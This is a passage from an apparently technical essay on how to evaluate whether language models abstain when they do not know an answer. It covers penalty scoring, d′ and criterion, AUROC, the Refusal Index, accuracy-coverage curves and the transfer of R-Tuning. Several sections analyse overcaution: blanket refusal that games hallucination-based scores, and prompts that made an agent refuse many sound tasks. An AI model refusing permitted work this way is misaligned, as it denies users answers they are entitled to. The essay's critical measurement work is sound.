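A model that refused every question would therefore rank first on hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would have come fourth on the main score among the 36 models in the original test, because only three scored above zero. They add that such behaviour is rare in practice. The two lowest attempt rates among the 36 models were 42 and 65 percent.

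Since then, small models have come much closer to universal refusal. *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B* (2026), another Artificial Analysis page, reports that the 1-billion-parameter model scored −1, the best result in its size class, by declining the vast majority of questions. Other models under 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis calls abstaining the more honest choice, which is fair because a model this small can't answer most of these questions. But a model could score just as close to zero by refusing almost every question, regardless of what was asked.

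Its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29 percent of the questions and scored −12 with an accuracy of 8 percent, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Qwen3.5 9B had twice the accuracy, 16 percent, but scored −53, which implies that it got about 69 percent of the questions wrong. Deleting two-thirds of Qwen's answers at random would raise its score to about −18, most of the way to MiniCPM5-2B's. The smaller model may still have chosen its refusals well, because it probably knew fewer of the answers. Its forced accuracy would settle this, but the published scores don't include it.

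The hallucination rate also counts toward Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index gives a weight of 10 percent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would earn the full 5 percent and nothing for accuracy. It would earn less if it attempted every question and got fewer than half right and the rest wrong.

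A reader who also checks accuracy can easily spot a model that never answers, but less extreme cases are harder. In the original test, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent. Jackson and colleagues classed Haiku as less knowledgeable but more reliable. But if GPT-5 had withheld 56 percent of its answers at random, it would have had an accuracy of 17 percent and a hallucination rate of 26 percent, almost the same as Haiku. A reader therefore can't tell from these two numbers whether Haiku refused at random.

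Combining scores can sometimes show whether a model's refusals tracked its knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, so roughly 93 percent of its right-or-wrong answers were right. If it had refused at random, it would have needed to get about 93 percent of the whole set right when forced to answer, and no model on the page had an accuracy above 68 percent. Its refusals therefore almost certainly tracked its knowledge on this benchmark. The scores don't show whether that skill had transferred from other subjects, because the benchmark doesn't compare subjects inside and outside a model's abstention training.

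The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. This means the model gave a wrong answer to 59 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59 percent of all its answers were wrong. The more questions a model answers correctly, the smaller the denominator. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68 percent and Net Score of 46 imply that it got only 22 percent of all questions wrong, but that still gives a hallucination rate of about 69 percent.

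### When the cost of an error is known

A single score is reasonable when everyone knows the penalty for an error in advance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. They propose that test instructions state a confidence target and the corresponding penalty for errors.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs a fixed penalty. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

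p − (1 − p) × penalty

The expected score for answering is above zero when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than penalty ÷ (1 + penalty). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 to 90 percent.

Over a whole test, the score is c − penalty × e. Of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' two models, the one that answers 80 percent of the questions scores higher for any penalty below about 8.4, and the one that answers 5 percent scores higher above that. Someone looking for quiz answers would choose the first, and someone checking drug doses might choose the second. For a given use, with a known penalty and a realistic mix of questions, the expected score is the right summary of how useful a model is.

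Many scores already contain a penalty, but models aren't always told what it is. AA-Omniscience's main score has a penalty of 1, which puts the break-even point at 50 percent, but the instruction is just to answer only if confident. A model that answers only when it is 80 percent sure follows this instruction sensibly but scores lower than it could. Pan and colleagues calculated a weighted score that subtracts 0.2 points for every attempted answer, right or wrong, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20 percent. The same policy can therefore be too cautious under one of these scores and about right under another. Telling models the penalty removes this ambiguity.

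It doesn't turn the score into a measure of transfer. In terms of the two refusal rates, the score is

base accuracy × (1 − false refusal rate) − penalty × (1 − base accuracy) × (1 − correct refusal rate)

so it changes with difficulty and with the refusal threshold as well as with discrimination. Take an out-of-domain set of 100 questions, 30 of them known, and an announced penalty of 3. A model that answers everything scores 30 − 3 × 70 = −180. If abstention training makes it refuse 90 percent of the questions at random, it scores −18. For a user who bears those costs, this is a large and real improvement, but it is entirely blanket refusal.

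The score can also fall when discrimination hasn't changed. The model that refuses 10 percent of known questions and 80 percent of unknown ones would score 63 − 3 × 6 = 45 on a set with 70 known questions. On the set with 30, it would score 27 − 3 × 14 = −15, which is worse than a model that never answers. A user who penalizes wrong answers this heavily would be right to prefer the model that never answers over this one at its current threshold, even though only this one can tell known questions from unknown ones.

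## Separating discrimination from willingness to refuse

The correct and false refusal rates don't depend on how hard a test is, but they rarely rise by the same amount when a model becomes more cautious. In the invented example, lowering the threshold raised the false refusal rate from 10 to 43 percent and the correct refusal rate from 80 to 97 percent. The gap between them shrank from 70 to 54 points, which looks like worse judgment, although only the threshold had changed.

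Signal detection theory converts the two rates into one number for discrimination and another for willingness to refuse.

### Overlapping distributions of doubt

Suppose a model refuses a question whenever some internal quantity, which we can call doubt, exceeds a threshold. Unknown questions usually produce more doubt than known ones, but doubt varies enough within each group that the two groups, plotted as bell curves, overlap. The false refusal rate is the share of the known curve above the threshold, and the correct refusal rate is the share of the unknown curve above it.

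If both curves are normal distributions of the same width, the two rates reveal how far apart the curves are. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If a model refuses 84 percent of unknown questions, the center of the unknown curve lies one standard deviation above the threshold. If it refuses 16 percent of known questions, the center of the known curve lies one standard deviation below. Subtracting one position from the other gives the distance between the centers, called d′ ("d-prime"):

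d′ = z(correct refusal rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The threshold cancels out, so moving it leaves d′ unchanged. A second number, the criterion c, gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two centers:

c = −½ × [z(correct refusal rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

When c = 0, the model is as likely to refuse a known question as to answer an unknown one. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering, and a negative c means it is biased toward refusing.

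The invented model's d′ is about 2.1 both before and after it becomes more cautious, while its c falls from +0.2 to about −0.9. A model that refuses at random has a d′ of zero at any refusal rate.

### The ParaRel results as d′ and c

On the training domains of ParaRel, LLaMA-7B refused 80.3 percent of unknown questions and 15.7 percent of known ones, according to the recalculation above. The z values are 0.85 and −1.01, so d′ is 1.86 and c is +0.08. On the held-out domains, it refused 84.2 percent of unknown questions and 48.6 percent of known ones. The z values are 1.00 and −0.04, so d′ is 1.04 and c is −0.48. Discrimination fell to a little over half its value on the training domains, and the model became more willing to refuse.

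The same conversion works for the other R-Tuning models. Figures before the arrow are for the training domains or subjects, and those after it are for the held-out ones.

| Dataset and model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 2.0 → 0.8 | +0.2 → −0.1 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 1.9 → 1.0 | +0.1 → −0.5 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 1.9 → 1.3 | 0.0 → −0.4 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | about 0 → about 0 | −1.6 → −2.0 |
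| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 0.4 → 0.3 | −1.2 → −1.1 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 0.6 → 0.7 | −0.1 → 0.0 |

OpenLLaMA-3B lost more than half of its discrimination on ParaRel, while its criterion changed only slightly. On MMLU, it discriminated very little to begin with. LLaMA-13B discriminated much better on ParaRel than on MMLU, even on the held-out domains.

c can fall even if the level of doubt at which a model refuses stays the same, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and the curves can move. Relative to the threshold, the center of LLaMA-7B's known curve rose by almost one standard deviation on the held-out domains, while that of its unknown curve rose by only 0.15. The threshold could therefore have stayed where it was while unfamiliar subjects raised the model's doubt, mostly about questions it could answer. Two refusal rates aren't enough to tell whether this happened or the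 threshold fell.

A direct measure of doubt could separate discrimination from willingness to refuse. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the probability of abstaining as a logistic function of a model's confidence and the question's difficulty, then estimates the implicit threshold from the fitted curve.

### ROC curves and AUROC

An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows discrimination without assuming normal distributions. It plots the correct refusal rate against the false refusal rate at every threshold, from refusing nothing to refusing everything. Random refusal gives a diagonal line, and better discrimination bends the curve toward the upper left corner. A model stays on the same curve when only its threshold changes and moves to a different one when its discrimination changes.

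The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown question produces more doubt than a randomly chosen known one. It is 0.5 for random refusal and 1 for perfect separation.

Drawing the whole ROC curve requires a graded measure of doubt, and a model that only answers or refuses gives a single point. One way to estimate the area under the curve from that point is to assume the equal-width normal model, under which AUROC is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d′/√2. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses this conversion. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, it gives an AUROC of 0.91 on the training domains and 0.77 on the held-out ones.

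The other way is to join the point to the two ends of the diagonal with straight lines. This needs no assumption about the curves and gives areas of 0.82 and 0.68. But the area depends on the threshold, so it falls from 0.85 to 0.77 for the invented model that only became more cautious.

Random extra refusals move a model in a straight line toward the upper right corner of the ROC plot. LLaMA-7B's held-out point lies below that line, so, as argued earlier, more caution alone probably can't explain its held-out results. That argument doesn't rely on normal curves.

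### The Refusal Index

The rank correlation that Pan and colleagues used in their prompt experiment is called the Refusal Index. It is Spearman's correlation between two rankings of the same questions, one by how likely a model is to refuse them and the other by how likely it is to get them wrong. The index is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

A single response reveals neither probability, and asking every question 100 times is expensive. Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two passes instead:

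1. In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse each question.
2. In the second pass, it gets only the questions it refused, with a prompt that forbids refusing. Any response that still isn't an answer counts as wrong.
3. The results of both passes fill the four-outcome table: known or unknown, answered or refused.
4. A statistical model called a Gaussian copula assigns each question two hidden scores, one for its tendency to be refused and one for its tendency to be answered wrongly. It assumes that the two scores together follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. Cutoffs on the scores reproduce the observed refusal rate and forced error rate, and a search finds the ρ that makes the four counts most likely.
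5. The formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) converts ρ into Spearman's correlation.

The invented model answers 45 known and 5 unknown questions and refuses 15 known and 35 unknown ones, which gives a ρ of about 0.84 and an index of 0.82. Random refusal would give zero. For LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, with the base model's answers used as forced answers, the index falls from about 0.83 on the training domains to 0.56 on the held-out ones.

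Difficulty has little effect on the index in at least one simple case. A model that refuses 10 percent of known questions and 80 percent of unknown ones has an index of about 0.88 when 70 percent of the questions are known, and 0.87 when 30 percent are.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. SimpleQA and the Wikipedia-based PreciseWikiQA contain factual questions. The other three come from FaithEval, where each question has a passage that is misleading, contradicts itself or lacks the answer. In the experiment with four prompts, the standard deviation across prompts averaged 9 percent of the mean for the Refusal Index, 22 percent for the F-score and 39 percent for the refusal rate.

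They also calculated AUROC from how often each model refused a question in 100 attempts. Its correlation with the Refusal Index across models was 0.85, higher than for any other score they tried. This is good evidence that two passes can replace the 100 attempts, but it isn't independent evidence that models tend to refuse the questions they would get wrong, since both measures rely on the same kind of refusals.

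The index had only a weak relationship with accuracy on SimpleQA (R² of about 0.24). GPT-4.1 answered 34 percent of the questions correctly and had an index of 0.28, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9 percent correctly and had an index of 0.52. But these accuracy figures are for overall accuracy, which drops when a model refuses, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions. Forced accuracy would have been a better measure of how much each model knew.

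Discrimination also varied with the kind of question. Across five models, the index averaged 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.56 with misleading passages, but 0.24 with contradictory passages and 0.32 with passages that lacked the answer. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.52 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.17 on the contradictory set. The contradictory and missing-answer sets have no correct answers, so the researchers mixed each with an equal number of PreciseWikiQA questions. The results on these two sets therefore partly reflect how well models handle unanswerable questions. Still, a high index on one dataset doesn't guarantee a high one on another.

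The estimates are fairly imprecise even with thousands of questions. The 95 percent interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite runs from 0.03 to 0.20. For Gemma-3-12B, the published estimate of 0.25 lies outside its interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Pan and colleagues found that estimating the index takes about 25 percent more questions than estimating selective accuracy with the same relative precision.

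### Willingness can change on its own

Several 2026 studies apply d′ and c to decisions other than admitting ignorance of a fact. They test whether prompts and training change discrimination, willingness or both.

Gupta and Tanwisuth studied safety refusals, a different kind of refusal in which a model declines harmful requests. They gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts that stressed eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, in three degrees of detail. More detailed prompts made the models more willing to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). The choice of priority affected both numbers, but it affected c much more.

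Three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 requests, too few to place them reliably. The pattern also held for the ten open models alone, which received 850.

However, prompts sometimes change discrimination. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that require an AI agent to use software tools. Each pair has a sound task and a version with a single fault, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification only on the faulty version. For example, one instruction asks the agent to find the boarding pass for a particular booking code, and the faulty version omits the code.

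GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 discriminated about equally well, with d′ values of 1.78 and 1.73. But GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to act, with a c of 0.47 compared with 0.01. The researchers then added either a mild or a strong instruction to show restraint:

| Model | d′: no instruction → mild → strong | c: no instruction → mild → strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 → 1.79 → 1.77 | 0.01 → −0.34 → −0.65 |
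| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 → 1.72 → 1.90 | 0.85 → 0.42 → 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 → 1.35 → 1.80 | 0.76 → 0.38 → 0.40 |

The strong instruction increased Claude Opus 4.7's refusals, but the increase was almost entirely blanket refusal. The share of sound tasks it refused rose from 19 to 41 percent, with no real gain in discrimination. The other two models did discriminate better, but their gain may not extend to other kinds of faults, because Liu and colleagues wrote the instruction with full knowledge of the benchmark's fault categories and told the models what to check for.

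Training can also shift willingness, and the shift can carry over to new tasks without any gain in discrimination. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* with questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. They nudged the internal activations of copies of four open models toward acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The trained models became more willing to act, but how well they distinguished helpful actions from harmful ones did not change significantly.

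The researchers then tested the models on six other benchmarks, including tests of when to call a software function and when to ask for missing information. The criterion moved toward acting in all 23 comparisons they scored. AUROC stayed within about 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it. Accuracy, averaged over cases for acting and cases for holding back, still rose by up to 6 points on benchmarks where a model had been too reluctant to act, entirely because the balance of errors changed.

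When Dong and colleagues instead trained the same models on correct answers, discrimination rose sharply on new questions from their own test, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. This gain did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

In this experiment, willingness transferred without discrimination. The shift was toward acting, and on yes-or-no questions much of it was a preference for the word "Yes". But the criterion also moved on the two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. Abstention training could plausibly shift willingness the other way, making a model more cautious on every subject while improving its judgment only on the subjects it trained on.

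### Unequal curves

The formulas for d′ and c assume that doubt varies as much among known questions as among unknown ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a closely related assumption, that evidence varies as much among correct answers as among wrong ones. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the ROC curve plotted in z values is a line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, the slopes implied that the evidence was 1.3 to 1.8 times as spread out for correct answers as for wrong ones. A separate fit implied the opposite for one model, so the distributions were probably not quite normal either.

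With curves like these, a d′ calculated from one point depends on the threshold. If the slope were 0.6 and LLaMA-7B started from its training-domain rates on ParaRel, lowering its threshold until it refused 48.6 percent of known questions would raise the calculated d′ from 1.86 to about 2.5. In fact, d′ fell to 1.04, so with that slope the drop would understate the loss of discrimination. For a change of threshold alone to explain both sets of rates, doubt would have to be more than six times as spread out among unknown questions as among known ones.

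The Refusal Index relies on a normal distribution too. Pan and colleagues compared the Gaussian copula with three alternatives and found that it fitted best on average, but this comparison is a weak test of the assumption. Once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one of the four counts is free to vary, and a copula with one adjustable parameter can usually match it exactly.

### Rates of 0 or 100 percent

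d′ is undefined for a model that refuses all or none of the questions in either group, because the z value of 0 percent is minus infinity and that of 100 percent is plus infinity. Gupta and Tanwisuth apply the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of questions in each group.

This correction can give a positive d′ to a model whose refusals don't distinguish unknown questions from known ones. If a model refuses every question in a set of 500 unknown and 50 known questions, the corrected refusal rates are 99.9 and 99.0 percent, which give a d′ of about 0.76. The risk is greatest on hard out-of-domain sets, which have few known questions. Pan and colleagues' published code avoids this by setting the Refusal Index to zero when a model refuses everything or nothing.

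### One point per model

A single pair of rates doesn't determine the shape of an ROC curve. Repeating the test with prompts that call for different levels of caution adds points, but those prompts can also change discrimination. Cacioli found that a cautious prompt reduced discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25 in d′-like units and barely changed the criterion.

A confidence score can give the whole curve from one run, but the model may not use that score to decide when to refuse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared open models' own abstentions with a rule that withheld the same number of answers, choosing those the model rated least likely to be true. On average, the models withheld more correct answers than the rule did, though the result varied widely and some models withheld fewer. A model can therefore have a high AUROC for confidence and still choose poorly which questions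 to refuse. Pooling several domains can also inflate the AUROC, because the score may only be separating easy domains from hard ones.

A grader that reads only the first sentence of each reply will miss some refusals. In the same study, 12.7 percent of replies contained an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7 percent contained one only later. For three model families, nearly all abstentions came after the first sentence.

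### Errors in the forced answers

All of these measures depend on forced answers, so if lucky guesses are more common on new subjects, d′ and the Refusal Index fall even when the model's judgment is unchanged.

On ParaRel, lucky guesses would have to make up nearly half of the base model's correct answers to raise LLaMA-7B's false refusal rate to 48.6 percent. This assumes that the model still refused 15.7 percent of the held-out questions it really knew, and refused lucky guesses as often as other unknown questions. Nearly half is a lot for free-text questions, even if some have only a few likely answers.

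Forced answers can also understate the information a model contains. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with simple classifiers trained on their internal activations. In every model, the classifiers identified true statements almost perfectly, whether or not the statements contained negation, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Further training largely corrected the answers. If such a base model answered a question wrongly, the question would count as unknown and refusing it would count as correct, even though the model contained the information needed to answer it.

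## Accuracy-coverage curves and the measures drawn from them

An accuracy-coverage curve shows the accuracy of a model's answers at every coverage, from answering only the question it is surest of to answering all of them. A user can read from it how accurate the answers will be if the model answers, say, half of what it is asked. AUROC doesn't provide this, because it measures how well the model's doubt separates unknown from known questions.

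The accuracy-coverage curve comes from research on selective answering, also known as selective prediction. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trace the field back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that recognize printed characters. They credit Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010) with the curve as a standard way to evaluate such systems. Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. Most of this literature plots selective risk instead of accuracy, which gives a risk-coverage curve, the same curve flipped vertically.

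### A curve from ten questions

Suppose a model gives forced answers to ten questions, each with a confidence score, and gets six right. An evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and finds the wrong ones in third, seventh, ninth and tenth place. Lowering the confidence cutoff one answer at a time traces the curve:

| Questions answered | Answer just added | Accuracy so far | With a perfect ranking | With a random ranking, on average |
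|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 2/2 = 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | right | 3/4 = 75% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 4/5 = 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 5/6 = 83% | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | wrong | 5/7 = 71% | 86% | 60% |
| 8 | right | 6/8 = 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 6/9 = 67% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 6/10 = 60% | 60% | 60% |

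A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first, so accuracy stays at 100 percent until coverage reaches the base accuracy of 60 percent, then falls. A random ranking gives the base accuracy at every coverage. All three curves end at 60 percent because the ranking makes no difference once the model answers everything.

### Five ways to summarize the curve

Coverage at a target accuracy is the largest share of questions the model can answer while staying at or above the target. With a target of 80 percent, the example model can answer six of the ten questions, so its coverage is 60 percent. In a large test set, a perfect ranking reaches coverage equal to the base accuracy divided by the target, here 60 ÷ 80 = 75 percent. With only ten questions, it reaches 70 percent.

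The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. The ten risks in the example range from 0 to 0.40 and average 0.22, so the AURC is 0.22. A random ranking would give 0.40 and a perfect one 0.11. The excess AURC (e-AURC) is the AURC minus the perfect ranking's value, which here is 0.22 − 0.11 = 0.11.

Average precision is the mean accuracy over the rows where the model adds a right answer. In the example, it is (100 + 100 + 75 + 80 + 83 + 75) ÷ 6, or about 86 percent. A perfect ranking scores 100 percent. A random ranking scores the base accuracy in a large test set, but averages 69 percent in this ten-question example.

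Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose another area in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Their generalized risk divides the number of wrong answers by all the questions in the test, including those the model has not answered. After three answers, the example model has a selective risk of 1/3 but a generalized risk of 1/10. The area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC) is 0.13 in the example, compared with 0.20 for a random ranking and 0.08 for a perfect one. It has a direct link to AUROC:

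AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × base accuracy × (1 − base accuracy) + ½ × (1 − base accuracy)²

Pairing each of the 6 right answers in the example with each of the 4 wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The model is more confident in the right answer in 19 of them, so its AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. The formula then gives 0.21 × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.13.

### Confident errors and the AURC

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC because AURC depends heavily on a few errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show why in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. They rewrite AURC as an error rate that weights each error by its place in the confidence ranking. With ten questions, an error on the most confident answer has a weight of 2.93, and an error on the least confident has a weight of 0.10. The weights average 1, so a random ranking gives an AURC equal to the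 ordinary error rate.

In the example, the error in third place contributes 64 percent of the AURC. If that error moved up to first place, AURC would rise from 0.22 to 0.37, close to the random value of 0.40. Yet the model would still be more confident in the right answer in 17 of the 24 pairs. AUGRC would rise only from 0.13 to 0.15, compared with a random value of 0.20.

Traub and colleagues found the same problem in real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, AURC favoured a system that was less accurate and worse at ranking its own errors than another. Four very confident errors, out of the better system's 446, had raised its selective risk at low coverage. Those four pictures were ambiguous or mislabelled. When the researchers compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

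Wrong labels are a serious problem in question answering too, because graders often reject a valid answer that differs from the reference. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 errors that their system made with especially high confidence on trivia questions. In 62 percent of them, the answer was acceptable or differed from the reference only in where it began or ended. On another dataset the figure was 34 percent. AURC gives the most weight to confident errors, which are also the most likely to be grading mistakes. If such mistakes are more common in an out-of-domain set, AURC will get worse there even if the model's judgment is just as good.

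### Why raw areas don't compare across test sets

All five summaries change with difficulty, even when a model separates known from unknown questions equally well. Take again the invented model that refuses 10 percent of known questions and 80 percent of unknown ones. Suppose its confidence scores put the questions it answers ahead of those it refuses, in random order within each group. On an easy and a hard test set, it gets these scores:

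| Measure | 70% of questions known | 30% of questions known |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 83% | 0% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| e-AURC (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Average precision | 90% | 64% |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A reader going by any of the first five rows would conclude that the model's judgment was much worse on the harder set. Even e-AURC nearly doubles, although its subtraction was meant to remove the effect of accuracy.

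The simplest correction is to publish the random and perfect values beside each score. A reader who sees an AURC of 0.48 next to a random value of 0.70 and a perfect value of 0.34 can tell that the ranking is well above chance. A single number is also possible:

rescaled score = (score − random value) ÷ (perfect value − random value)

This gives 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, whether high or low scores are better. But difficulty can still affect the values in between. For the model in the table, rescaled AURC falls from 0.70 to 0.62 and rescaled average precision from 0.67 to 0.48. Rescaled AUGRC stays at 0.70, because the base accuracy cancels out of the formula and leaves 2 × AUROC − 1. An evaluator who wants to know whether discrimination has transferred can therefore report AUROC.

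Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, recommend the opposite choice, AURC, because AUROC can improve when a system gets worse. They took an image classifier and turned its 300 least confident right answers into wrong ones. This lowered its accuracy from 95.3 to 92.3 percent and made it no better at any cutoff. Its AURC got worse by 38 percent, but its AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because the added errors were easy to spot.

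Someone choosing between two systems for the same job should side with Ding and colleagues, since a user cares about the number of right answers as well as their ranking. Their experiment also matters for tests of transfer, because it shows that AUROC depends on which questions are unknown, though not on how many. A new test set full of questions about very obscure people could raise a model's AUROC just because those questions are easy to recognize as unknown.

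### R-Tuning's average precision

Models trained with the padding version of R-Tuning answer every question, so Zhang and colleagues could rank all their answers. They ranked them by a weighted combination of two probabilities, that of the answer and that of the statement of certainty. On MMLU, LLaMA-7B had an average precision of 59.1 percent on the training subjects and 68.7 percent on the held-out ones. The higher score on held-out subjects looks like very strong transfer.

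However, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, with no abstention training, went from 58.2 to 66.4 percent. Its answers were also more accurate on the held-out subjects, at 38.6 percent compared with 33.3, so a random ranking would score about 5 points higher there. Most of R-Tuning's 9.6-point rise therefore did not come from learning to abstain. The relevant comparison is between the two models on the same questions, where R-Tuning was ahead by 0.9 points on the training subjects and 2.3 points on the held-out ones.

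Other rows are less favourable. On the held-out domains of ParaRel, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 percent with R-Tuning and 78.1 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. OpenLLaMA-3B scored about 25 percent on both halves of MMLU, roughly what a random ranking would give a model that gets a quarter of the questions right.

Rescaling these scores requires each model's accuracy on all the questions. Zhang and colleagues report this accuracy for the variant that sorts training questions by how varied the base model's ten answers are. They compare that variant with an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answers each question ten times and whose confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. The rescaled scores below are recalculations. The training domains or subjects appear before each arrow, and the held-out ones appear after it.

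| Dataset and model | Accuracy on all questions, R-Tuning variant (%) | Average precision, R-Tuning variant (%) | Rescaled, R-Tuning variant | Rescaled, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 65 → 43 | 94 → 76 | 0.84 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.52 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 70 → 48 | 95 → 81 | 0.84 → 0.63 | 0.69 → 0.48 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 42 → 46 | 65 → 68 | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.21 → 0.35 |
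| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 42 → 52 | 66 → 73 | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.32 → 0.40 |

The apparent improvement on new subjects almost disappears on MMLU, but the ranking does seem to get worse on ParaRel. If doubt followed the equal-width normal curves used for d′, the harder questions alone would lower LLaMA-7B's rescaled score from 0.84 to only about 0.79, but the actual score is 0.59.

The R-Tuning variant ranks its answers better than ordinary fine-tuning in every row, including on held-out material, which is evidence of some transfer. But its lead is smaller on held-out material in three of the four rows. For LLaMA-7B, the lead falls from 0.16 to 0.07 on ParaRel and from 0.18 to 0.05 on MMLU. Part of the lead may come from the variant's finer confidence scale. Confidence for ordinary fine-tuning is a share of ten answers, which can take only ten values and leaves many questions tied.

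### A transfer claim based on AURC

The same difficulty effect appears in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward derived from AURC. The model states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The higher an answer's confidence ranks within a batch, the larger the reward if it is right and the larger the penalty if it is wrong.

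After training on HotpotQA, the model had an AURC of 0.44 on two versions of that dataset and 0.41 on six other datasets, including trivia, science and math questions. But the untrained model's AURC was also lower on the other datasets (0.44, compared with 0.60). Training improved AURC by 0.16 on familiar material and by 0.03 on unfamiliar material. For a second model, trained on math problems, the improvements were 0.17 and 0.04. Luo and colleagues conclude that the ability transfers to new domains, and rightly base this on comparisons between models on the same datasets.

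It is less clear whether the ranking improved on the unfamiliar datasets, because AURC also falls when a model gets more answers right. On those datasets, as coverage shrank from 50 to 10 percent, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 62.0 percent for the trained model and from 54.9 to 59.1 percent for the untrained one. The trained model was more accurate at both points, but its accuracy rose less. Two points on an averaged curve are only rough evidence, but they fit a gain in overall accuracy better than an improvement in ranking.

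Luo and colleagues also tested coverage at a target accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. They chose a confidence cutoff on 1,272 questions to reach 75 percent accuracy, then applied it to 1,273 others. The model trained on AURC answered 38 of these (3.0 percent) and got 30 right (78.9 percent). A rival trained to match its stated confidence to its accuracy answered 18 (1.4 percent) and got 13 right (72.2 percent), missing the target. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance. Both models got between 57 and 59 percent right when they answered every question, so a perfect ranking of their answers by confidence would have let them answer about 77 percent of the questions at the target accuracy.

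### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study selective prediction under a change of domain in language processing. They trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of text in Wikipedia passages. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. The other datasets covered news articles, trivia, web searches and questions that require several facts to answer.

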